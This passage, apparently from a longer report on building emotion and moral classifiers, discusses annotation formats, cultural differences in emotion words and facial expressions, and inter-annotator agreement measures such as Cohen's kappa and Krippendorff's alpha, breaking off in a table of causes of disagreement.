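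When annotators must choose exactly one label, one person's answer can't record any of the four kinds of missing boundary. Someone who sees anger mixed with disgust has to drop one of them, and someone who sees slight anger has to call it either anger or neutral. With ten annotators, a split vote recovers some of the lost information, but it doesn't show why they disagreed.

Critics of Ekman's method, notably Russell in 1994, objected that a short list also limits what people can report. Someone who sees hunger or concentration in a scowl would probably have to choose anger from a list of six emotions. The typed answers in Cowen and Keltner's experiment don't rule out this problem, because the suggestions were drawn from emotion terms and were unlikely to prompt anyone to type "hungry". So a list of emotions may work well for deciding which emotion a face shows but poorly for deciding whether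 it shows any.

### Several labels and degrees of intensity

Annotators can record blends of emotions if they can choose several labels. GoEmotions allowed this, and it also let annotators suggest missing emotions during two pilot rounds, which covered 3,000 and then 2,000 comments. Demszky and colleagues added desire, disappointment, pride, realization, relief and remorse. They dropped boredom, doubt, heartbroken, indifference and calmness because annotators seldom chose them or couldn't agree on them. People are often bored or calm, so the final list is a better guide to what readers can detect in Reddit comments than to what people feel.

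A longer list captures finer distinctions but makes the classifier's task harder. Demszky and colleagues scored their classifier with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and false ones. It averaged 0.46 with all the categories, 0.64 when they merged the emotions into six groups, and 0.69 with only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. One drawback of merging is that "anger" then includes disapproval, whose most typical words are "not", "don't" and "disagree". A classifier trained on the six groups would therefore be scored as correct if it labelled a polite disagreement as anger.

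Allowing several labels also makes chance agreement more likely. The two more active annotators of the Hemingway passages could choose up to three of eight emotions for each passage. They chose the same first emotion for 42% of the passages and shared at least one emotion for 62%. If they had picked at random, they would have matched 12.5% of the time with one emotion each, and shared at least one 46% of the time with two each. Chance could therefore explain part of the rise from 42% to 62%, which makes it weaker evidence that the annotators had noticed different parts of the same blend of emotions.

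Annotators can still apply different standards in this format. According to Öhman and colleagues, one GoEmotions annotator chose almost two more labels per comment, on average, than others who read the same comments. If one annotator marks only anger and another marks anger and disgust, the first may need stronger evidence before adding a second label, so the missing label doesn't necessarily mean she rejected disgust.

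Rating each emotion separately lets annotators record borderline degrees as well as blends. BRIGHTER annotators chose every emotion that applied and rated it 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high), with 0 for absent. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators gave it 1 or more and the average of all ratings is above 0.5. Suppose five people rate the anger in a message as 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.6, so the message counts as angry, although most of them saw no anger. If the first person had given 1 instead of 2, the average would have been 0.4 and the message would not have counted as angry.

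Muhammad and colleagues also combine the ratings into a single intensity. They round the average up according to the main text of their paper, but down according to the formula in its appendix. Under the appendix formula, the message in the example contains anger with an intensity of zero. They released the individual ratings, so other researchers can apply their own rule. Researchers can also use these ratings to distinguish cases with the same average. For example, the average is 1 whether three people all see mild anger or one sees strong anger and the other two see none.

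A list of six emotions still leaves some out. Muhammad and colleagues told the annotators of the Algerian Arabic texts that bitterness or jealousy might involve both anger and sadness. Annotators can therefore label a jealous message, but it gets the same label as a message from someone who is angry about one thing and sad about another.

Builders can also ask annotators to compare messages, for instance by choosing the angrier of two. Two people who disagree about where anger begins may still agree on the order, so rankings work well for borderline cases and for annotators with different standards. But as with the pairs of actions in Scruples, a ranking doesn't show whether either message is angry at all.

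Free description gives annotators the most choice but creates the most work for the people building the classifier. For one Hemingway passage, one annotator chose anticipation and fear from the list, while another wrote "pessimism" instead. These answers are close in meaning, but a program that compares labels finds no match. Ohman and Koufakou left such words out when they trained their classifiers, and they acknowledge that this can make annotators seem to disagree less than they did. Free description is probably most useful in a pilot, where it can show what the list lacks before thousands of people have used it.

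### Scales and the spread within one label

For IEMOCAP, Busso and colleagues recorded ten actors in pairs, performing plays and improvising scenes such as an argument with an airline over lost luggage. Three evaluators chose emotion categories for each turn in the conversation. Two others chose among five drawings of a figure to rate the turn's valence, its arousal and how dominant the speaker seemed, so they didn't have to agree on what a word like "frustration" means.

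In one improvised scene, a woman tells a friend that she is getting married, and he replies, "Oh, no way." One evaluator labelled his reply as happiness, one as surprise and one as excitement, so it has no majority label. Two other evaluators rated its valence 4 and 5, and both rated its arousal 4. These ratings capture what the three labels have in common. But the same two evaluators rated the arousal of his earlier "What?" 4 and 2, so evaluators can disagree on scales as well.

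In *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026) compared IEMOCAP's emotion categories with its ratings of valence, arousal and dominance. The ratings varied considerably among turns with the same category. Turns labelled happy, for instance, covered a wide range of arousal and dominance. They conclude that categories hide emotional nuance and that the field needs continuous scales.

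The spread shows that the category leaves something out, which is a good reason to store the ratings too, but it doesn't show that the category is wrong. A man dozing in the sun and a woman who has just won a race can both be happy without being equally excited. Two very different emotions, such as anger and fear, can also have almost the same valence and arousal. Scales handle differences of degree well, but they reduce a blend of emotions to a single point, and a point near the middle could represent mixed feelings or hardly any feeling.

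Larsen and colleagues also ran three existing models on IEMOCAP, one for the words, one for the voice and one for the face. The models assigned the same label to only 4.18% of the turns and three different labels to 54%. Larsen and colleagues take this as evidence that words, voice and face carry different emotional signals.

The figures are too close to chance to support that. Three programs choosing at random among seven emotions would all agree 2% of the time and all differ 61% of the time. Other researchers had trained the three models on other material with different sets of labels. The voice model could not output "disgust", and AffectNet, which the face model was trained on, has no category for frustration, the majority label for about a quarter of the IEMOCAP turns that have a majority label. One actor in each recording had 53 markers stuck to the face, which may have made the face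 model less accurate because it was trained on ordinary photographs. The argument would be far stronger if three models trained on IEMOCAP's labels still disagreed this much.

The length of the labelled segment matters too. Busso and colleagues assumed that emotion stays constant within a turn because turns last only 4.5 seconds on average. Larsen and colleagues found that the face model's predicted emotion often changed during a turn, which is some evidence against the assumption. They also found that the model was least certain when its prediction changed, but this is almost guaranteed, because the prediction changes when two emotions have nearly equal probability.

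### How much the annotators see

In one IEMOCAP scene, an actor says, "Look. It's a nice day. Why are we arguing?" The voice is calm, and the face goes from neutral to an exaggerated smile. All three models classified the line as happiness, but the evaluators chose anger or frustration. They had watched the conversation in order and knew the two characters were quarrelling.

The Hemingway annotators read the whole book before they started labelling. On its own, the sentence "Chew it well, he thought, and get all the juices" could easily describe someone enjoying a steak, though nobody in the study labelled it out of context. In the book, an exhausted old man is forcing himself to eat raw fish to keep up his strength. One annotator chose disgust, anger and anticipation, and the other chose anger and anticipation and added "determination".

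Le Mau and colleagues found that when people saw both a face and a scenario, the scenario influenced their judgments of emotion more. According to *Emo Pillars* (2025), Yang and colleagues analyzed GoEmotions comments and found that more labels fit a comment when its context is missing. Some apparent blends of emotion in data sets without context may therefore be several guesses about a single feeling.

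Showing annotators the context helps only with the boundaries that depend on it. It also takes longer, and it can create a mismatch between annotators and classifier, because a classifier that is given one message at a time can't learn to detect a quarrel that only the annotators read. Annotators should see what a stranger would see if the aim is to predict how a message will strike a stranger. If the aim is to find out what the writer felt, they should see as much as possible, and the builders will have to accept that the classifier can't always match them.

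Context also includes how realistic the material is. *EmoS* (2026) criticises laboratory recordings such as IEMOCAP as too unlike ordinary life. Busso and colleagues chose to record actors for IEMOCAP because recordings of real quarrels tend to have poor sound and raise privacy problems.

### "Neutral", "unclear" and blank

An annotator who doesn't mark any emotion may have found none, may be unsure, or may have stopped paying attention. GoEmotions instructed annotators to choose "neutral" when they weren't certain that the writer expressed any emotion, so that label, 26% of the total, covers both unemotional comments and ones whose emotion was unclear. In BRIGHTER, "neutral" means that none of the six listed emotions is present, so a text that expressed only pride could count as neutral. Neither "neutral" label is a good source of unemotional examples for training a classifier.

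A separate "unclear" option lets annotators say that they lack context. GoEmotions had a box for comments that were difficult to label, but annotators used it at very different rates. Among those with at least 100 annotations, the share of comments they marked as very unclear ranged from 0 to about 12.6%. Builders also have to decide what to do with these answers. FER+ has "unknown" and "not a face" labels, and *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022) left out images for which one of these had the most votes. A classifier trained on the remaining images gets no examples of faces that people can't read.

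The third Hemingway annotator labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages, although "no emotion" was an option. Ohman and Koufakou attribute this to low engagement with the task. If they had stored each blank as "no emotion", the data would contain nearly 1,500 judgements that this annotator never made.

### The case for categories

Larsen and colleagues argue against categories but describe their advantages fairly. Annotators and users already know words like "angry" and "sad", which makes labelling simple. Researchers have compared speech classifiers on the same few categories for years, so they can measure progress. Categories also sometimes work better than scales when there are few examples to learn from or when the emotion is weak.

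Larsen and colleagues' own results seem to support categories too. When they kept only the turns on which evaluators agreed about the category, the voice model's F1 score rose from 0.33 to 0.50. Keeping only the turns with similar ratings on the scales didn't help. But the models were predicting categories, so this test favoured turns with clear categories.

The strongest practical argument for using categories rather than scales is that people have to act on the output. A call centre can have a rule that angry customers go to a supervisor. If the program reports a valence of 2.1 and an arousal of 3.8, a manager has to decide which combinations justify the transfer, and that decision creates a category with a sharp boundary. Scales let her put the boundary where the call centre needs it, but she can't tell from those scores whether a caller is angry about the bill or frightened by it.

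## How labels vary with culture and language

A call centre that serves several countries can't assume one boundary for "angry" will suit all its callers. Languages divide emotions among words differently, people show the same emotion more or less openly, and observers can read the same face differently. These differences are easy to confuse because a data set usually stores only the final label. If Japanese annotators label fewer clips as disgusted than American annotators, the Japanese word may be narrower, the people in the clips may have shown less disgust, or the annotators may have read similar expressions differently.

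### What "disgust" covers

English speakers use "disgust" for their reaction to both rotten meat and a politician who takes bribes. In an experiment reported in *The Words for Disgust in English, Korean, and Malayalam Question Its Homogeneity*, 30 native speakers of each language rated their emotional reactions to stories. The ratings differed significantly by language for stories about disgust, but not for stories about anger, fear or sadness. With so few people per language, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences for those three emotions.

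The English word "disgust" covered reactions to bad tastes, sources of infection, blood, sex and moral violations. According to *Grima*, Korean speakers used their translation only for bad tastes, infection and injury, and speakers of Malayalam, a language of southern India, used theirs for none of the five. Other experiments found that the usual Malayalam and Hindi translations refer mainly to moral violations. The Malayalam results conflict, but none supports treating the translations as equivalent to "disgust". In those other experiments, speakers of English, Hindi and Malayalam all associated moral violations with a different facial expression from unclean substances. A face classifier's "disgust" and a text classifier's "disgust" may therefore be different categories even within English.

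For *Mapping the everyday concept of disgust in five cultures* (2024), Schweiger Gallo, El-Astal and colleagues asked 517 people what came to mind for English "disgust", Spanish *asco*, German *Ekel*, Arabic *garaf* or Chinese *yanwu*. Bugs came up in all five samples. Nausea was a common answer only in the American, Spanish and German samples, and American and Chinese participants linked the word to anger. People listed only what occurred to them first, so a missing answer doesn't show that the word excludes that idea.

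Some psychologists, including Jonathan Haidt and Paul Rozin, think moral disgust is an emotion separate from anger. The textbook chapter *Disgust* reports their observation that many languages, including French and German, use one word for both physical and moral disgust. The shared word is weak evidence that moral disgust is a separate emotion, because the moral use may be a metaphor, as when people call a remark cold without feeling cold.

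Reactions to particular events suggest that disgust is distinct from moral condemnation. In *Deconstructing disgust as the emotion of violations of body*, 96 Americans, 96 Malayalam-speaking Indians, 136 Japanese and 194 Egyptians read stories about degrading acts. Threats to health elicited disgust but were considered barely immoral, while acts that threatened nobody's health seemed immoral but elicited more anger than disgust. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* reports that judgements of disgust and immorality correlated significantly for 5.5% of participants, about what a 5% significance threshold would produce by chance.

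An annotator who reads "The mayor's lies are disgusting" will choose disgust if she goes by the writer's vocabulary, but may choose anger if she goes by what the writer probably felt. If the labels are translated into Korean, disgust could seem an odd choice. Dataset builders can avoid much of this problem by asking annotators separately whether the writer finds something dirty or revolting and whether the writer condemns someone's conduct.

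### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

Linguists call it colexification when one word expresses two concepts. Persian has one word for grief and regret, and a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for grief and anxiety. In Rotuman, spoken on an island north of Fiji, *hanisi* means both love and pity, as Science News reports. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues collected such cases for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. For each of 20 language families, they linked the concepts that shared words, then divided them into closely linked groups.

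They compared the families' groupings using an adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance, unlike the plain Rand index in the brain study by Westlin and colleagues. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings. Pairs of families averaged 0.09 for emotion words and 0.35 for colour words. Because sparse networks can make the index artificially low, the researchers also averaged only the pairs that were more alike than chance would predict, which gave 0.22 for emotion and 0.41 for colour. This selection favours similarity, and only 57 of the 190 pairs passed it for emotion.

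Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages, which include Vietnamese. Neighbouring language families tended to group emotions more similarly. Jackson and colleagues see this as support for constructionism, because neighbours borrow one another's concepts and often share ancestors. The correlation with geographic distance had a magnitude of only 0.26, so distance accounts for about 7% of the variation. A basic emotion theorist can also reply that differences in vocabulary don't establish differences in experience, since English speakers use "aunt" for both a mother's sister and a father's sister without confusing the two.

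Jackson and colleagues also found a shared structure. Valence best predicted how concepts grouped in 13 of the 19 language families they could test, and arousal did in the other six. However, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* gives evidence against treating valence and arousal as labels that work in every language. People watched the same videos and described their feelings in English or Japanese. After correction for disagreement within each language, ratings of amusement, fear and several other emotions correlated above 0.9 between the two languages. Valence ratings correlated at 0.74, and arousal ratings at about zero.

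The two findings are compatible because the studies addressed different questions. Jackson and colleagues examined what separates emotion words, and they took their valence and arousal scores from 200 online participants instead of from speakers of each language. In the video study, viewers rated their own arousal, and English and Japanese speakers may have understood that question differently. Recording arousal instead of labels such as "anger" therefore doesn't avoid the translation problem, because the word "arousal" also has to be translated.

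### How openly people show a feeling

The video study also recorded viewers' faces. A model could use the average facial reaction to a video to predict the average feeling it evoked, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. A model trained in one country did worse in the other. Rescaling the expressions within each country, by subtracting the average intensity and dividing by the standard deviation, removed most of this loss. Expressions of joy and disgust, for instance, were much more intense in North America and Europe. Without rescaling, a model trained in the United States would tend to classify a delighted Japanese viewer as mildly pleased.

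Rescaling made sense because everyone had watched the same videos. But in a call centre, one country's customers might really be angrier, perhaps because their deliveries arrive late, and rescaling would erase that difference. The measurements may also exaggerate the Japanese viewers' restraint. American raters and a network that had learned from English speakers in India annotated the faces, and both could have missed subtle movements that Japanese raters might have noticed.

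Dialect theory compares such differences to regional accents. People who interact a lot develop small habits of expression that strangers find harder to interpret. The theory allows for a common core of shared expressions, and *Vocal communication across cultures* notes that frowns will probably never function as smiles. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes Ekman's classic evidence for that core. Members of a remote community in Papua New Guinea posed their reactions to situations such as the death of a child, and Americans recognised the poses with high accuracy.

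Inagaki, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions*, used neural networks to compare collections of face photographs from different countries and found differences in the facial movements. But the photographers may also have given different instructions, so a classifier's failure on another country's photographs isn't necessarily due to culture.

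### Himba piles and a Trobriand threat

Many Himba people in northwestern Namibia live by herding goats and cattle and have little contact with outsiders. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, compared 54 Himba participants with nearly 70 visitors to a Boston science museum. Everyone sorted 36 photographs of faces into piles by feeling. The photographs showed six African American people, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half of each group heard the six emotion words in their own language before and during the task.

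When participants did not hear emotion words, the Americans sorted happy, angry, fearful and neutral faces into separate piles but mixed sad faces with disgusted ones. The Himba participants put smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together, but did not separate scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. They mostly described their piles as actions, such as laughing or looking at something. Americans used an average of 4.45 emotion words to describe their piles, compared with 0.81 for Himba participants. Hearing the emotion words changed the Himba piles only a little.

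Gendron and colleagues also calculated the share of faces that ended up in a pile dominated by the intended emotion, which was 49.6% for the Himba participants and 67.1% for the Americans. The researchers had no chance level to compare these figures with. A face alone in a pile also counted as consistent, so someone who put each of the 36 faces in its own pile would have scored 100%. The difference between the groups may therefore depend partly on how many piles each group made.

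Sorting can't show that the Himba participants were unable to tell a scowl from a pout, just as sorting laundry by colour doesn't show that a person can't tell wool from cotton. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an online essay, argues that free sorting is a poor way to disprove basic emotion theory because people might sort by something other than emotion. It also argues against trying to prove the theory by having people match faces to supplied words, since the words might teach them the categories.

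Gendron and colleagues list six earlier experiments with remote peoples, and only those that gave participants words or stories found strong agreement. The Paul Ekman Group, the company Ekman founded, replies that people in rural India and the United States described faces similarly in their own words. But *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence, in two studies in Tanzania, that emotion perception is universal.

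Words also seem to affect how people sort emotions within one culture. Frye and Lindquist, in *Language and emotion concepts in the predictive brain*, describe patients with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of what words mean. The patients sorted emotional faces into positive, negative and neutral piles, while healthy people made six or more piles. The disease may damage other abilities the task requires, so the result supports a role for words but doesn't prove it.

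A study in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea is harder to dismiss, because the participants gave a clear answer that differed from the Western one. Crivelli, Russell and colleagues showed four faces to 58 adolescents there and 58 in Madrid and asked which person was about to attack (*The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, 2016). In the Trobriand sample, 78% chose the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers call fear. In Madrid, the most common choice was the scowl, at 47%. Guessing would give 25% for each face.

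Crivelli and colleagues used a story in this task because an earlier test with single words had given an odd result. In that test, 56% of 36 other Trobriand adolescents matched the gasping face to the word for anger, and only 6% matched the scowl to it. All 36 matched the smile to happiness. The word for anger may have been a loose translation, but that can't explain the answers about an attacker. The participants were young and the photographs showed Western faces, so the result may not hold for adults looking at their neighbours. It also shows only how people read the face, not whether Trobrianders gasp when they threaten someone, though Crivelli and colleagues cite observations of similar threat displays in other small societies and in Maori dances.

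### Millions of videos, and who labelled them

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) used 6 million videos from 144 countries to study how people use expressions in everyday life, which studies with a few dozen faces can't show. One network labelled the expressions, and another identified the context, such as a wedding or fireworks. The researchers calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context in 12 world regions, then compared the regions. Triumph, for example, went with sporting events, and awe with fireworks. The associations were 70% preserved across the regions.

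The context network might have been influenced by the faces in the videos, so for half of the 6 million, the researchers used a network that took only titles and descriptions as input. The results were similar though slightly weaker. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, add that neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones.

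English-speaking raters in India labelled the expression network's training clips. Barrett objected in Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* that these raters shared a culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". The clips averaged fewer than 1.5 ratings each, so more than half had only one.

The objection applies more strongly to the names of the expressions than to the pattern. Because the network applies the same labels everywhere, even labels from raters in India can show that similar faces appear at weddings in Brazil and in Canada, but not that Brazilians and Canadians would call those faces by the same name. The network also can't detect a local expression for which the raters had no label, which could make regions look more alike than they are.

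*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) later addressed the problem by recruiting raters in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. The study asked 5,833 people to face a webcam and copy expressions from 4,659 photographs, and to rate those expressions on 48 emotions and mental states, in four languages. Other participants from the same country then rated the copies. Because many people copied each expression, a network trained on the copies could not rely on the age, sex or clothing of the person in the original photograph.

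The network had a separate output for each emotion word in each country, 288 in all, and had no information about which words were translations of one another, so it could learn whether people in two countries used "joy" and its translation for different faces. It found 28 dimensions of facial expression, of which Brooks and colleagues count 21 as widely shared. Overall, 63% of the words' meaning was preserved across countries. The expression that people in three countries called awkwardness was associated with determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela.

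Five of the 21 shared dimensions were not statistically significant in Ethiopia, which had the smallest sample. The 37% that countries did not share combines real differences in meaning with poor translations and sampling error. All participants had a webcam and chose from the same list of concepts, and the Indian participants answered in English, so the study provides little evidence about herders in Namibia or Indians who think in Malayalam.

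### A common centre and local borders

In Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, Cowen argues that everyone accepts both consistency and variation, and that the useful question is what exactly is consistent. If emotion categories have no sharp boundaries, people in two cultures can agree about the clear cases and still label the borderline cases differently.

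Annotators in two countries could rank 100 messages from mildly annoyed to furious in exactly the same order, but one group might start to use "angry" at the 41st message and the other at the 61st. Their rankings would agree perfectly while their hard labels differed on 20 messages, and both findings would be correct. A classifier trained on the first group's labels would mark those 20 messages as angry, although annotators in the second country would not.

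Cultures can differ over central examples of an emotion as well as over where its boundaries lie. The English word "disgust" covers moral offences that its Korean translation leaves out. Most Trobriand participants read the gasping face as a threat, even though it is a textbook example of fear. The evidence supports a common core across cultures, but it doesn't show that the core consists of the six faces in Ekman's photographs.

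### The Moral Machine

Moral judgements also vary between countries. On the Moral Machine website, visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, such as a child or an elderly man. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In most places people preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences differed.

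Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan and Indonesia, and the Southern cluster was mostly Latin American countries and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. In the Southern cluster, the preference for humans over pets was weaker and the preference for women was stronger.

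The clusters describe the average answers well enough, but they don't establish that the world has three moral cultures. The method builds a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar countries, and it would produce branches even if countries differed only gradually. The participants were also self-selected visitors to the website, mostly college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. They may represent their countries poorly, and the ways they differ from the general population may vary by country.

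Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised a more damaging objection in 2020. The website made people choose between, say, a man and a woman, so even someone who thought the car should ignore sex had to favour one of them. When Bigman and Gray let people answer that the car should treat both alike, most did. A classifier trained on the original answers would learn a preference that many participants in every cluster would have rejected.

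### Background and offence

Hate speech labels differ between countries even when annotators share a language. In a 2024 study by Nayeon Lee and colleagues, annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. The majority label was the same in all five countries for only 56.2% of the posts.

Translation can't explain the disagreement between countries, but chance explains some of it. If people in all five countries split 60 to 40 the same way over a post, and each country's label was the majority vote of five people, the five labels would match only 15% of the time. Researchers should compare vote shares and recruit more annotators for disputed posts before calling a difference cultural.

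Differences within one country can be just as important. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that annotators in the United States who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. An all-American panel could therefore produce quite different labels depending on who was in it, and a moderation tool trained on those labels could remove harmless posts by Black users.

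### Whom to recruit, and when to keep labels apart

If a label is meant to record a group's judgement, the annotators should come from that group. For a moderator who wants to know whether teenagers in Lagos will find a post insulting, the best annotators are those teenagers. If the label is meant to record what a writer meant, the annotators should know the writer's dialect and jokes. The GoEmotions raters in India, for instance, could have missed some of what American Reddit users meant.

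Builders who work in several languages should store the word the annotator chose and translate it later, if at all. They can then have every group label some of the same items. In one test, two emotion words count as equivalent if speakers' ratings of the same faces correlate at 0.80 or more. "Disgust" and its Hindi and Malayalam translations failed this test. Even passing it wouldn't justify merging hard labels, because a correlation doesn't measure a shifted border like the one between the 41st and the 61st message. If two groups differ consistently by more than people within each group do, separate label sets are safer. A single classifier can still learn from both sets, with one output for each group, as the network of Brooks and colleagues did.

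Muhammad and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers' scores varied widely across the languages in BRIGHTER. Models have usually been trained on far less text in some of these languages than in others, so a lower score isn't a measure of cultural distance. The model may have failed to understand the basic meaning of the sentences.

Nationality is a poor predictor of a person's view. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another find a post offensive. That is a large gap for a survey, but in an equal mix of the two groups, nationality accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers, and guessing a person's answer from their nationality would be wrong 40% of the time. Facial reactions also vary within a country. In the video study, one American's recorded reaction captured on average 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American reaction, and one Japanese viewer's captured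 3.1% of the Japanese average.

More detailed demographic categories don't necessarily help predict how an individual will label a post. Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2023 that adding annotators' demographic groups to a toxicity classifier did not significantly improve its predictions of their individual labels. Developers still need to know annotators' backgrounds to check whether they have left a group out, but they have to ask an individual annotator to find out what she thinks of a post.

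## Measuring disagreement between annotators and finding its causes

Builders can't question every annotator about every post, so they usually start with a single measure of how much the annotators agree. This measure depends on both how common a label is and how consistently annotators apply it, and it doesn't show why they disagreed.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose Ana and Ben read the same 100 comments and mark whether each one expresses anger, then whether each one expresses grief. Their raw agreement for each emotion is the share of comments on which they give the same answer.

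| | Anger | Grief |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 20 | 2 |
| Both say no | 60 | 88 |
| Only Ana says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only Ben says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.23 |

Ana and Ben would agree on some comments even if they answered without reading. Each says yes to anger in 30 comments and no in 70. Two people who said yes at random to 30% of comments would both say yes 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both say no 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

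kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the raw agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. For anger, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, so Ana and Ben got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. For grief, each says yes to only 7 comments, so chance agreement is 0.87. Ana and Ben agree on more comments than they did for anger, but kappa is only (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23.

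In an extreme example from Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, two raters both say yes to 90 items out of 100, disagree on the other 10, and get a kappa of −0.05, which means their agreement is slightly worse than chance. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a real case in which two examiners rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53. Both said yes to 52 of those 53, and kappa was 0.18. When the paper changes the data so that the 53 matches are split almost evenly between yes and no, kappa rises to 0.77.

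### Why rare emotions look unreliable

Few comments express grief, so its kappa will tend to be low even if people recognise it as easily as anger. Suppose each annotator marks an emotion in 95% of the comments that express it and in 5% of those that don't, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the comments express the emotion, raw agreement is about 0.91 and kappa is 0.81. If only 5% do, raw agreement is the same but kappa drops to 0.45.

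The low kappa is still a useful warning that an annotator's yes labels are much less trustworthy when the emotion is rare, even though her skill hasn't changed. When 5 comments in 100 express the emotion, she correctly marks 4.75 of them on average and wrongly marks 4.75 of the other 95. Half of her yes labels are therefore false, compared with 5% when the emotion is common.

Critics also object to how kappa defines chance, because annotators don't guess on every item. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that two people may agree on most items because they are both right, and kappa doesn't count this as real agreement. Statisticians have proposed several alternatives. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, partly because it stays close to raw agreement when most items belong to one category. The B-statistic for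 Ana and Ben's grief labels is 0.89.

That closeness is a drawback for someone who wants to detect grief. Ana and Ben agreed on only 2 of the 12 comments where either saw it, and a figure of 0.89 hides this. Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein suggested a better remedy in 1990, which is to report agreement on yes and agreement on no separately. Agreement on yes is the share of all yes answers that the other person matched. It is 40/60, or 0.67, for anger and 4/14, or 0.29, for grief. Agreement on no is 0.86 for anger and 0.95 for grief.

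### Krippendorff's alpha

Basic kappa needs two annotators who have labelled the same items, but many data sets have more annotators, each of whom labels only some of the items. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this, and *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* notes that it requires only two labels per item. Alpha equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is how much the annotators disagreed and D_e is how much they would disagree if all the labels were shuffled among the items. For ratings, alpha can count a pair such as 0 and 3 as a larger disagreement than 2 and 3. Alpha is 0.53 for Ana and Ben's anger labels and 0.24 for their grief labels, so rare emotions lower alpha as well as kappa.

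Alpha and kappa can differ even for two annotators with no missing labels, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes them as equivalent in that case. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own rate of saying yes, while alpha pools the two rates. Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 comments. If Ana says yes to 60, Ben says yes to 70, and they agree on 60, both measures are 0.13. If Ben instead says yes to only 30 and they still agree on 60, alpha is 0.20 but kappa is 0.26. Kappa doubles in this example even though the annotators' standards differ more, which makes alpha the safer choice for emotion words.

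Researchers often call agreement scores in certain ranges "moderate" or "substantial", following a scale from 1977. James notes that these thresholds aren't universally accepted. A fixed threshold makes little sense when the same two annotators can score 0.81 on a common emotion and 0.45 on a rare one, even if they label both equally well.

### What agreement can't establish

If everyone who saw the cropped photograph of Serena Williams labelled it "fear", raw agreement would be perfect even though every label was wrong. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They point out that annotators can agree because they share a flawed assumption or misread an instruction in the same way. Dataset builders can also produce agreement on purpose. For example, a rule to mark anger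 whenever a message contains a swear word would raise agreement, but annotators following it would label "That was bloody brilliant!" as angry.

Labels with low agreement can still be useful if each message has enough of them. If r is the reliability of one person's labels, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k people as k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r). With r = 0.20 and ten people, the result is 0.71. One annotator's label would then be a poor guide to whether a message seems angry, but the average of ten would rank messages fairly well. The formula assumes that annotators depart from the average independently of one another, and averaging doesn't remove a mistake they all make. Even a good ranking of how angry messages seem may not match how angry their writers were.

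### Six reasons for a split vote

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. For instance, if one annotator labels a furious, gloating message as anger and another labels it as joy, neither has made a mistake. The definition excludes errors, such as lapses of attention, so a split vote isn't always human label variation.

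*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into three groups: the data, the task and the annotators. For emotional and moral labels, it helps to separate six causes, because they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One person fails easy items, answers very fast or leaves blanks | Retrain or replace that person |
| Unclear instructions | Many people split over the same rule or pair of labels | Rewrite the instructions and relabel a sample |
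| Missing context | The split shrinks when people see more | Supply the context or offer "unclear" |
| Blended content | The same person chooses both labels if allowed | Allow several labels |
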